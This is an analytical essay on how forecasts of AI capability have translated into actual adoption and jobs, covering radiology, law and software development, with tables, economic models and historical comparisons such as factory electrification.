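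Dinov (2025), in *Back to the future*, an essay comparing AI with nuclear energy, says that data doubles every 12 to 14 months and computing power, following Moore's law, every 18 months. At those rates, data would grow 380- to 1,000-fold in ten years and computing power about 100-fold. Dinov argues that people can't keep up with this much data and that AI can help them, including in remote patient care. The first point is reasonable, but the growth rate of data, like the claim that medical knowledge doubles every 73 days, measures quantity rather than usefulness. A hospital that stores 1,000 times as much data doesn't have 1,000 times as many scans with a confirmed diagnosis. Dinov also writes that the main constraint on AI is often who takes responsibility for its rare failures, which growth rates can't predict.

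In an essay published by the University of Iowa (2024), the writer recalls a lecturer in the first year of medical school cheerfully announcing the end of his own profession, radiology. The essay explains Moore's law in a footnote, but Hinton's forecast didn't depend on the price of computing.

### What Hinton predicted

Hinton told a conference in Toronto that it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, would do better than radiologists within five years. The New Republic quoted him as adding, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down.

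Hinton's forecast extrapolated a trend in capability. Neural networks had improved quickly at classifying photographs since 2012, and he expected the same improvement with scans because a network can learn from far more images than a doctor sees in a career. He didn't publish a curve or say which test would settle the question.

The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, found the argument compelling at the time. He now distinguishes the prediction that AI would take over image-based diagnosis, which was within Hinton's expertise, from the advice to stop training radiologists, which depended on much outside it. Getting from the prediction to the advice also required assuming that radiologists would have little work left once AI read images better than they did.

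| Claim | Situation in late 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AI will read images better than radiologists within five to ten years | True in many tests, unproven across everyday practice | Partly right |
| AI will replace radiologists' work | About 10% more US radiologists than ten years ago | Wrong |
| People should stop training radiologists | Record number of training places in 2025, and a shortage | Wrong |

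### Accuracy in tests

Read narrowly, the first claim came true within about a year. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that CheXNet, a model released in 2017 and trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But pneumonia is only one of many things radiologists look for, and most later models also searched for just one condition in one type of scan.

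The strongest recent result comes from a much broader model, DAMO RADAR, which checks abdominal CT scans for 146 findings in 18 organs. Alibaba's DAMO Academy and several partners published it in September 2026. According to Qazinform's *Alibaba’s AI detects cancer from CT scans*, the model learned from more than 400,000 examinations and their accompanying reports, so specialists didn't have to label every scan. On nearly 40,000 real examinations, its average AUC was 0.913. Given one patient with a condition and one without it, the model therefore scores the patient with the condition higher about 91% of the time.

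Twenty-six radiologists from 14 institutions also read the scans of 300 patients. The model's average performance was better than that of all 15 junior radiologists and eight of the 11 senior ones, according to figures in 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), a Chinese news report. In ordinary work, though, radiologists also consider symptoms, medical history and laboratory results. The developers say the model is for research only and needs prospective studies, which follow new patients instead of using old scans.

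Radiologists read scans 30.7% faster when they used RADAR as an assistant. The effect on accuracy is less clear because news reports give different results. 澎湃新闻 reports that sensitivity, the share of real cases that radiologists found, rose by about 10%, while NDTV Profit's *AI Model That Can Detect Cancer And 150 Conditions* reports 10% fewer missed diagnoses. If a radiologist finds 70% of cases, a 10% increase in sensitivity raises that to 77%, which cuts the number missed by 23% rather than 10%.

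### Accuracy in practice

Good test results have misled hospitals before. In the 1990s, radiologists did better in trials when simple software marked suspicious areas on mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer. Researchers later examined 430,000 mammograms taken at 43 American clinics between 1998 and 2002. At the seven clinics that adopted the software, doctors performed 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer.

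Mousa describes a 2004 experiment that suggests why. Specialists who saw the computer's marks found barely half of the cancers, while another group who read the same films without marks found 68%. Many of those using the software seem to have assumed that an unmarked film showed no cancer. Modern models are far more accurate, but doctors may also trust them more.

Combining people and AI should still help in principle, because they make different mistakes. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist quoted by Knowable Magazine, imagines an AI tool that finds 95% of lung nodules and radiologists who find 90%. If their errors were unrelated, together they would miss one nodule in 200. But some nodules are hard for both to see, and the radiologist must recognise the AI's false alarms.

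The best evidence that combining AI with radiologists can work comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. In the trial, AI estimated each woman's risk, and a second radiologist read only the highest-risk mammograms. Compared with standard double reading, the number of readings fell by 44%, and radiologists found 29% more cancers. Results published in 2026 showed that cancers diagnosed between screenings were no more common than with two readers. The trial supports Hinton's view of accuracy better than any test on old scans, though it covers one disease and a radiologist still read every mammogram.

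### How much hospitals use it

By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised 1,357 medical devices that use AI. Of these, 1,041, or 77%, were for radiology, according to a CNN article, *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026). These figures count the devices that companies may sell and don't measure how much doctors use them. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the radiology models that Mousa describes, but only a minority of the scans that American radiologists read.

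By one 2024 estimate, 48% of radiologists used some form of AI, which would include someone who used one tool for one kind of scan. In a 2025 survey, only 19% of respondents who had begun testing or using AI in radiology reported a high degree of success.

In 2023 Kevin Wu and colleagues searched 11 billion American insurance claims, dated from 2018 to mid-2023, for billing codes created specifically for medical AI. Only two uses had more than 10,000 claims: assessing coronary artery disease and diagnosing diabetic eye disease. Claims miss many radiology tools because hospitals can't bill for them separately, so true use is higher. Even so, the claims show that the number of authorised devices is a poor guide to clinical practice.

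The old mammography software spread much faster. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, began paying an extra $7 per mammogram for it in 2001. By 2010 radiologists used it for about 74% of American mammograms, despite its poor results. Payment seems to have mattered more than performance, so a forecast based only on the software's accuracy would have underestimated its spread.

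### Jobs, vacancies and pay

The economist Christoph Herpfer says the number of active American radiologists has grown by about 10% in ten years (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). A recruiting site counted 7,469 open positions in May 2026, a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay was $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. An earlier estimate of average pay, $520,000, was 48% above the 2015 level, while consumer prices had risen by about a third over the same period.

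At the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system, the radiology staff grew by 55%, from about 260 to more than 400. Lohr (2025), in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*, reports that the clinic uses more than 250 AI models. One measures the volume of a kidney instantly, which saves a radiologist 15 to 30 minutes. Mayo's growth is far above the national average, but it shows that a hospital can use a lot of AI and keep hiring. AI didn't necessarily create the jobs, because an ageing population and wider insurance coverage also increased demand.

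Following Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists would have made the shortage worse. Radiologists train for five or six years after medical school, so stopping in 2017 would have begun to reduce the supply in about 2022. Losing 1,000 trainees a year, somewhat fewer than the 1,208 places offered in 2025, would have left the country with about 5,000 fewer radiologists by now. Hospitals can't quickly replace missing years of trainees, so the advice was risky even if the prediction had a good chance of being right.

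### Hinton's own assessment

In a 2025 email to Lohr, Hinton said he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He wrote that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected a combination of AI and radiologists to interpret most images within a few years.

He went further in June 2026, in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, calling his forecast "a bad prediction". He had not expected cheaper reading to lead to so many more scans. He also hadn't known enough about the job, because he had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who didn't much like people and had found a post where he only interpreted scans.

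Hinton still thinks that AI will eventually read nearly all scans, with radiologists consulted on a few difficult ones. He doesn't know whether there will be more radiologists or fewer. This forecast is much weaker than the original, and it will be hard to prove wrong because it has no date.

### Automating a task and replacing a job

Hinton predicted how well AI would do one task. The number of radiologists a hospital needs depends on more than that:

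radiologists = (scans × reading time per scan + hours of other work) / hours worked by each radiologist

A study of staff radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest supervising examinations, advising other doctors, teaching and checking requests for scans. The table starts with 100 radiologists and assumes that their other work grows in line with the number of scans. The 25% increase is the growth in American radiology caseloads between 2018 and early 2025.

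| Case | Time spent reading | Cut in reading time | Needed for the same number of scans | Needed for 25% more scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, AI as an assistant | 36% | 30.7% | 89 | 111 |
| Hospital, AI reads everything | 36% | 100% | 64 | 80 |
| Radiologists who only read | 100% | 50% | 50 | 63 |

With AI as an assistant, growth in demand more than cancels the time saved. If AI read everything alone, the hospital could manage with fewer radiologists, though it would still need most of them. But the 36% figure is old, and a reader of Mousa's article pointed out that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read, which puts their jobs closer to the bottom row.

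### Why capability did not become replacement

AI models often perform worse at a new hospital, by as much as 20 percentage points. Hospitals use different scanners and settings, and developers tend to train models on clear images with undisputed diagnoses. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistook surgical staples for bleeding. Of the models whose test sites were reported in 2024, 38% had been tested at only one hospital. Better models trained on more varied scans should solve much of this problem, and general models like RADAR should also end the need for a separate program for every condition.

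Regulation is harder to overcome with accuracy alone. The FDA accepts an assistive tool if it works as well as tools already on the market. A tool that works without a doctor must also detect and reject any scan it can't handle. IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic eye disease, is one of the few tools that the FDA allows to work alone, and only for adults not already diagnosed with the disease, when their photographs are sharp enough. Medicare and Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final reading. A hospital that let AI read alone would lose that payment, however accurate the AI was.

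Ángel Morales, a Spanish radiologist quoted in Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos*, says European law also requires human oversight. But the European Union has postponed the requirements its AI law sets for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, so those requirements can't explain why adoption has been slow so far.

Someone must also pay when a diagnosis is wrong. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of American malpractice payouts, and many insurers cover only readings that a physician has approved. They fear that one faulty program could harm patients at hundreds of hospitals, far more than one careless radiologist could. MedicalBrief reports that radiologists are therefore likely to check every AI result themselves, which uses up much of the time saved. The maker of IDx-DR avoids this problem by agreeing to cover damages when its software makes a mistake under the approved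 conditions. Better models would make such promises cheaper, but companies would still have to be willing to offer them.

Demand also rises when reading gets faster. In the early 2000s, hospitals replaced film with digital images, and within a year radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital became 27% more productive with X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans. Mousa reports that the hospitals laid off no radiologists. Americans with insurance had 60% more imaging per person in 2008 than in 2000. One likely reason is that digital systems cut the typical wait for an X-ray report from more than three days to about a day and a half. If AI cuts reading time by 30.7%, the number of scans has to rise by 44% to keep radiologists' total reading time the same. Demand has grown that much before, though nobody can say how much of that growth came from faster reading.

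More scans protect radiologists' jobs only while each scan needs some of their time. If AI could legally read scans alone, demand could double without giving people any more scans to read. A shortage of other staff could then limit the number of scans. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, reports that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer imaging technologists, who take the scans, than expected for a labour market its size.

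| Obstacle | Would better models remove it? |
|---|---|
| Reading is only part of the job | No, unless AI also takes over the other tasks |
| Performance drops at new hospitals | Mostly, though each hospital would still need to test them |
| Rules and payment require a physician | No, but they would strengthen the case for changing the rules |
| Liability | Partly, because there would be fewer errors to pay for |
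| Demand rises as reading gets cheaper | No, but radiologists would gain little from it if AI could read alone |

Issue Number One (2026) reports that AI isn't yet easing radiologists' workloads enough to meet rising demand, because new algorithms need so much checking. Álvaro Palazón, a Spanish radiologist quoted by Xataka, says that AI creates more work than it saves, partly because false alarms lead to further tests.

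### The company that cut its radiologists by 60%

iKang, a Chinese company that runs more than 150 health-check centres, had a very different experience. According to Gong, Li and Liu (2026), in *AI Didn’t Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One*, it reduced its radiologists from 400 to 160 while still reading about 8 million images a year. It began testing AI in 2021 and introduced it everywhere in 2025.

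At iKang, AI now reads each scan first and marks suspicious areas. A radiologist then examines the whole scan and makes the final decision. The company estimates that this halved reading time. iKang also moved most of the reading from local branches, which typically had two radiologists each, to 16 regional centres.

Each radiologist now reads about 50,000 images a year, up from 20,000. Halving the reading time would by itself have doubled each radiologist's output and cut the staff to 200. The further reduction to 160 probably came from sharing work between branches and from new bonuses for extra reading. iKang says that accuracy improved and that complaints, already few, fell by about half. These are the company's own figures, and no outside study has confirmed them.

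Several conditions at iKang made AI more likely to reduce jobs. Its radiologists did little except read scans, and a general physician wrote the final report. More than 60% of its customers come through employers that buy annual check-ups, so faster reading doesn't lead doctors to order more scans as it does in a hospital. The company also owned the branches and could reorganise them all at once. It still kept a radiologist on site at some branches to meet local rules.

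Gans compares radiologists to canaries in a coal mine. Their work looked unusually easy to automate, so the survival of their jobs should make people less worried about other jobs. iKang weakens that argument, because its AI was neither legally allowed nor able to work alone, and most of the jobs still disappeared. A rule that a person must check every scan guarantees work for some radiologists without setting how many.

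The radiologists who stayed at iKang were generally the more experienced ones. That saves money now, but the company will eventually have to replace them. Wu (2026) warns in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that people can't safely hand over a task unless they understand it well enough to notice the machine's mistakes. Junior radiologists have traditionally learned this by reading large numbers of routine scans, which iKang now gives to AI first.

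## Law and software development: adoption at two speeds

Lawyers, like radiologists, need a licence and are accountable for their mistakes, which should slow the spread of AI. Most software developers need no licence and can often test a program in seconds. AI coding tools spread early and fast, as these differences suggest, but lawyers' use of AI has since risen quickly too. In both professions, people started using AI well before their organisations changed the work around it, so a forecast can be right about how widely AI is used but wrong about its results.

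### The legal singularity

The best-known forecast for law comes from Benjamin Alarie, a law professor at the University of Toronto. Alarie (2016) argued in *The Path of the Law* that more data and better machine learning were leading to a "legal singularity". Aidid and Alarie (2023) developed the idea in a book, *The Legal Singularity*. Their argument has five steps.

1. The law is uncertain because many of its rules are vague, and most people can't afford an expert to interpret them.
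2. Legal advice is largely prediction, since a lawyer estimates what a court would decide.
3. As more court decisions become available as data, machine learning can make these predictions quickly and accurately.
4. Governments can then replace vague standards with very specific rules. A speed limit could vary with the traffic, or with each driver's experience.
5. Eventually, practically every legal question has an immediate and just answer, which Aidid and Alarie call "functional completeness".

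The third step relies on a trend. An abstract in The Living Library's *Law in the Future* also predicts a legal singularity, starting from the premise that technology improves "at an exponential rate". *How Artificial Intelligence Can Make Law Radically Better*, a set of slides by Aidid and Alarie, divides legal information into an analogue era from 1440, a digital era from 1950 and a computational era from 2015. Unlike Kurzweil's forecast for 2029, their forecast could not be refuted by any year's results, because their definition of the legal singularity includes no date and no required level of accuracy.

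According to *Engineered Autopoiesis* (Markou, 2026), a critique of Aidid and Alarie's book, the book's main evidence that prediction works is their models' accuracy of more than 90% in predicting outcomes under one doctrine of American tax law. The doctrine asks whether a transaction has any real purpose besides saving tax. Accuracy under one doctrine is a weak guide to the rest of the law. The figure also needs a baseline, because if the government won 85% of such cases, a program that always predicted a government win would be right 85% of the time. Alarie also has a commercial interest in the idea, because he runs Blue J, which sells AI for tax research and used to employ Aidid.

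### Can a model predict law that responds to it?

In *Techno-Utopianism for Lawyers?*, a mostly favourable review, Alschner (2023) objects that the book confuses two kinds of predictability. Lawyers already give their best guess at what a court will do, and machine learning also produces probabilities, but the legal singularity requires certainty because the law itself has to settle the answer. A better model might raise the chance of a correct guess from 80% to 90%, but it can't make a vague rule specific. Programmers can turn some laws into code that gives definite answers, though Alschner notes that this is laborious and often impossible. He adds that legal data are scarce and incomplete, while many of the book's examples, such as adjustable speed limits, depend on plentiful traffic data.

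People also change their behaviour once they can predict the law. In *Ex Machina Lex*, Christopher Markou and Simon Deakin use the question of who counts as an employee to illustrate the limits of machine learning. Suppose a model learns that courts treat drivers as employees when a company sets their hours. Companies might then stop setting hours and control drivers through pay and customer ratings instead. Courts would have to decide whether drivers under the new arrangement still count as employees, and more data about the old contracts wouldn't settle it.

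New precedents create a related problem. Markou cites the computer scientist Reuben Binns, who observed that one judgment can overrule many earlier ones, whereas one new data point may hardly change a trained model. This objection was stronger in 2016 than it is now, because a language model can read the new judgment before it answers. But the model can't learn from the judgment alone how courts will extend it to situations that nobody has litigated.

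Other critics think a perfectly predictable system would lack part of what gives law its authority. Robert Weber, in *Will the 'Legal Singularity' Hollow Out Law's Normative Core?* (2020), argues that such a system would be more efficient in a narrow sense but would undermine the rule of law. Markou says people accept legal decisions partly because judges give reasons and the losing side has time to contest them. He argues that automation would move discretion to whoever chooses the data and sets the thresholds, rather than remove it. One of his examples is Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which officials calculated welfare debts using software that spread people's yearly income evenly over fortnights. The government later conceded that this was unlawful.

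Blue J's *The Legal Singularity (Ch. 5)* summarises Aidid and Alarie's replies to their critics. They say the critics defend an ideal of law that doesn't exist, since most people can't easily find out what the law requires. They also say that AI uses the same established rules and facts as lawyers, and that treating people according to their circumstances can make the law fairer. They answer the fear that law would freeze by arguing that it can have no gaps and still be unfinished. Blue J adds that people would still need to campaign for legal changes.

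The reply about access is a strong argument for cheaper legal advice, but it doesn't show that law can become complete. The distinction between complete and finished law also weakens the forecast, because if people keep changing the law, new uncertainty keeps appearing and the models have to catch up. The remaining prediction, that AI will answer questions about settled law quickly and cheaply, is plausible but much less dramatic than a singularity.

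### Lawyers moved faster than their firms

The share of Texas attorneys who use AI rose from 30% in 2024 to 62% in 2026, according to the State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys' AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026). Legal research was the most common use, reported by 53% of users. ChatGPT was more popular than any specialised legal tool, so many lawyers didn't have to wait for their firm to buy a specialised one. Among attorneys who avoided AI, 59% gave ethical concerns as a reason.

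Surveys by legal publishers show the same trend. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) reports that the share of law-firm attorneys using AI at least three times a week rose from 27% to 47% in a year. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) surveyed more than 700 lawyers, and its 83% includes any use at work. The two surveys' percentages aren't comparable, because the questions and respondents differ. Some surveys count a lawyer who asks a chatbot to shorten one email as a user, along with one who drafts every contract with AI.

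Firms have changed less than one would expect from these numbers. LawSites' *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026) describes a survey of more than 1,300 legal professionals by the legal software company 8am. Nearly 70% used generative AI for work, but most firms had no formal AI policy or training. The North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026) compares several such surveys and also finds that use of AI has outpaced changes in firms' operations. At the law firm BCLP, lawyers were eager to use AI, but the firm's vetting, training and governance slowed adoption, according to Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows*.

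Court records show why firms are careful. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. By November 2025 the researcher Damien Charlotin had collected more than 500 court decisions, from several countries, that dealt with such inventions. His count includes only errors that someone noticed, and it can rise simply because more lawyers use AI. In October 2025 two American federal judges acknowledged that their own staff had used AI to draft orders that contained errors.

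Specialised tools reduce the problem but do not remove it. Researchers at Stanford and Yale tested legal research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in 2024 and found false or unsupported statements in 17% to 33% of answers. Newer models probably do better, but the D.C. Bar tells its members that they remain responsible for verifying the final output, however they produced it. Checking uses up some of the time that AI saves, which may help explain why Bloomberg Law found high use but only modest gains in efficiency.

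### A software company that doubled its output

Software companies have pushed AI much harder. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review, and merging adds them to the shared code.

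The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Merged pull requests per engineer, the official measure, rose 2.31-fold.

AI probably caused only part of this increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after first using AI, and allowed for changes that affected the whole company in the same month. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold gain. Output rose by about 12% when developers started using AI, and the rest of the gain built up with continued use. Two other statistical methods gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think these methods attribute too much of the growth to general changes over time, but the size of the effect is uncertain given the range of estimates.

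The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which is evidence that developers weren't gaming the public target by, for example, splitting one change into two. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. But He and colleagues didn't measure what the added code achieved, and they treat their result as an upper bound for the industry because the company had many new projects and didn't limit spending on AI tools. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories started since 2022. The estimate for older repositories was 12%, which could be due to chance.

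Reviewers could not keep up with the additional code. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company responded by giving more of the reviewing to AI.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
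| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not increase, which rules out a sudden collapse in quality but not slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain because nobody fully understands it.

### From code to finished products

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied later stages of software development, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, because developers from the same period might have been using AI privately.

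The study covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests the next lines as a developer types. Interactive agents write and edit code with the developer, and autonomous agents complete assigned tasks alone. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three.

| What developers produced | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
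| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions issued to users) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, the figure often quoted, but releases rose by only 30%. The 180% is an average of each person's percentage change. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% for the least active quarter of developers and by 62% for the most active quarter. Since the most active developers write most of the code, total output grew less than the average suggests.

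Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gain with a production function that combines code from AI, X, with human effort, H. In a simplified form with equal weights, it is

Y = [0.5 · X^ρ + 0.5 · H^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which Nordhaus used for capital and labour. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. With human effort fixed, doubling X raises output by 21% and a tenfold increase raises it by 26%. Even unlimited code would raise it by no more than that. Software also passes through several stages. If the 21% gain feeds into another stage with the same formula and fixed human effort, that stage's output rises by only about 9%.

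People's work at these stages includes reviewing changes, making them work together, fixing what breaks and deciding what to release. AI can draft much of this work, but a plausible draft may take up someone's time, as Epoch AI found when it tested models on its own staff's tasks. Some of the extra code is longer than it needs to be or belongs to experiments that nobody meant to release, so the 17-fold rise in lines is not a good measure of useful work.

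Demirer and colleagues tracked new applications in the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. From mid-2025, the number of new applications rose sharply in the App Store and the Chrome Web Store, more slowly in Google Play, and hardly at all on SourceForge. Yet total use of new applications in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, didn't rise in any of the four. A growing share of new applications failed to reach even a modest audience.

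Downloads may have stayed flat because the new applications are worse or because people need time to discover them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The data also leave out software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses. A bank that automates its accounts benefits in a way no app store records, so flat downloads don't show that the extra code was worthless.

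### What makes adoption fast or slow

The choice to use AI on a task can be written as a simple comparison. Suppose AI saves T hours of drafting, checking its work takes C hours, and an hour is worth h dollars. If p is the chance that an error gets past the check and L is what the error would cost, AI is worth using when

h · (T − C) > p · L

Suppose a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, AI saves her four hours per draft, checking takes one hour, and one draft in 100 contains an error she misses. She saves $900 of time per draft, so AI pays as long as an error costs less than $90,000. A mistake in a routine letter costs far less than that, but one that loses a large commercial case may cost far more. Better AI raises T and lowers p, but professional rules can keep C high even when the AI rarely makes mistakes.

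| Factor | Software development | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error | Often low, because developers can restore an earlier version | A client may lose a case, and the lawyer may face sanctions |
| Ease of checking | Automated tests catch many faults | Citations are easy to check, but the strength of an argument isn't |
| Regulation | Most work needs no licence | In most places, only licensed lawyers can represent clients in court |
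| Access to data | Huge public collections of code | Many judgments are public, but contracts, advice and settlements are mostly private |
| Reorganisation needed | Review, testing and release | Hourly billing, junior training, insurance and court procedure |

These factors vary as much within a profession as between professions. Writing code for a pacemaker is closer to surgery than to writing a phone game, and sorting thousands of documents before a trial is closer to programming than to arguing in court. A forecast for "law" or "software" therefore averages over tasks that AI will take over at very different times.

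Hourly billing shows why reorganisation matters. If AI cuts a task from ten hours to five, a firm that charges by the hour loses half its fee unless it finds more work or raises its rate. A fixed fee would let it keep the saving, but the firm would have to change its contracts, its budgets and how it judges junior lawyers.

### Why electricity took forty years

*The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economist Paul David, describes the same problem in American factories. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. A steam-powered factory ran all its machines from one engine through long rotating shafts and belts. Owners who electrified usually began by replacing the engine with a large motor and keeping the shafts, which saved little.

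The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. This required new factories, and it made little sense to abandon old ones that still worked. Electric motors supplied about half of factory power by around 1920, and manufacturing productivity rose rapidly over the next decade. A law firm that uses AI to write the same memos and still bills for them by the hour is like a factory that switched to electric power but kept its old shafts.

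Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described how such a change would look in economic statistics in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose a company produces 100 units and then moves a tenth of its staff from production to redesigning the work. It now produces 90 units with the same wage bill, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The redesign is an investment, but statisticians don't count it as output. When it pays off, output rises without any recorded increase in capital, and productivity looks better than it is. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like the letter J. They estimate that correcting for unmeasured investment related to computers would raise the level of American productivity in 2017 by 15.9%.

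The productivity J-curve is a useful warning against judging AI by its first few years of productivity data. But an economist could also use it to excuse any disappointing result by saying that the gains are still to come. Testing the claim requires evidence that companies are making the investment, such as records of staff hours spent on training and redesign. If companies buy AI without reorganising anything, there is no reason to expect productivity to rise later as the curve predicts.

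Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, applied this history to AI in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They separate new methods, the products built with them, people's first use of those products, and the slower changes in organisations and laws that bring most of the benefit. They expect the whole process to take decades, especially where errors are dangerous. They also distinguish how many people use AI from how much they use it. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by late 2024, but it assisted with only an estimated 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

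### Would more general AI spread faster?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that companies might delay using weaker AI systems and then suddenly adopt a more capable one. Current models take a lot of work to deploy, he wrote, because someone has to connect them to a company's data and redesign tasks around them. A system that could join a company like a remote employee would need much less of this work, because it would read the same documents, use the same software and take instructions by email.

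The delay for AI may be shorter than the history of electricity suggests. A factory owner had to build a new factory, while a company can access a new AI model through computers it already owns. More capable AI can also remove bottlenecks that earlier AI created. When human reviewers fell behind at the company He and colleagues studied, AI took over much of the reviewing within months. The company had to change its process, but it didn't have to wait for old equipment to wear out.

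Software is the easiest case for this argument, though, because the company could decide how much human review it wanted. A law firm can't let AI replace an advocate in court, however general the system is, and even a new employee needs permission, supervision and someone to answer for mistakes. iKang, the Chinese company that cut its number of radiologists by 60%, moved quickly only after it had tested AI for several years and centralised the reading of scans. General systems should shorten the technical part of adoption, and most of the remaining delay may then come from the time that courts, insurers and regulators need.

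### Comparing adoption with capability

The US Census Bureau surveys a large sample of businesses every two weeks, and in September 2023 it began asking whether they had recently used AI to produce goods or services. The share answering yes rose from 3.7% then to 9.7% in August 2025, a 2.6-fold increase in 23 months, or one doubling about every 17 months. Over the same period, METR's task horizons would have grown about tenfold at the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, and more than 50-fold at the four-month rate.

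Late in 2025 the bureau broadened the question to AI use in any business function, such as marketing or bookkeeping. About 18% of businesses then said yes. Joining the two series makes adoption appear to almost double in a few months, but most of that jump came from the new wording. The 17-month doubling time applies only to the old question, and answers to the new one need a separate trend line.

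Even within one survey question, the share of businesses using AI is an odd measure to compare with a task horizon. It can't exceed 100%, so the old figure of 9.7% could double only three more times. A company also counts as a user whether it uses AI for one task or a thousand. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on one AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, but the company would have given the Census Bureau the same answer throughout.

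| Measure | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on one AI tool per developer, one company | July 2025 – April 2026 | 2 months |
| METR's task horizons | depends on the trend chosen | 4–7 months |
| Law-firm attorneys using AI three or more times a week | 2025–2026 | 15 months |
| US businesses using AI (old Census question) | September 2023 – August 2025 | 17 months |
| Texas attorneys using AI | 2024–2026 | 23 months |

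The figures range from two months to 23, depending largely on whether a forecaster counts users or measures how much they use. The fastest figure comes from a single company that had just introduced the tool. Output also grew far less than spending, with pull requests per developer rising only about 1.7-fold while spending per developer rose about 20-fold.

### What to measure before extending a trend

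A forecaster who wants to apply a capability trend to a particular field would need several measurements from that field:

- the share of paid hours that people spend on tasks like those in the capability tests
- how often AI's work is good enough to use, and how long people take to check it
- how quickly the next stage can expand, such as the supply of code reviewers or judges
- who must approve the work by law, and who pays when it is wrong
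- how much the final product changed when AI improved in the past

Data on software releases allow a rough backtest. In Demirer and colleagues' data, autocomplete raised releases by 10% in 2022, and all three generations of tools together raised them by 30% by the end of 2025, so the newer tools added about 18%. METR's task horizons doubled at least six times over those years, so each doubling accompanied an increase in releases of less than 3%. If horizons double three times a year, a forecaster who trusted this relationship would predict that releases grow about 9% a year, while one who assumed that output grows in proportion to task length would predict that they grow eightfold.

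The 3% figure comes from only two data points, and the tools changed in ways that task horizons don't capture. The figure could also rise abruptly if AI became good enough to take over testing and release decisions, because these stages, which people still handle, now limit the benefit of faster work earlier in the process. Forecasters should therefore track how long finished code waits for approval as well as how fast AI writes it.

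Law lacks even this rough calculation, because its surveys count lawyers who use AI rather than measure what clients receive. Useful measures would include the price of a simple will, the cost of a contract dispute and the time from filing a claim to judgment. Some of these could improve while others worsen. If AI makes claims cheaper to prepare, people may file more of them, and with the same number of judges, cases would take longer to reach judgment.
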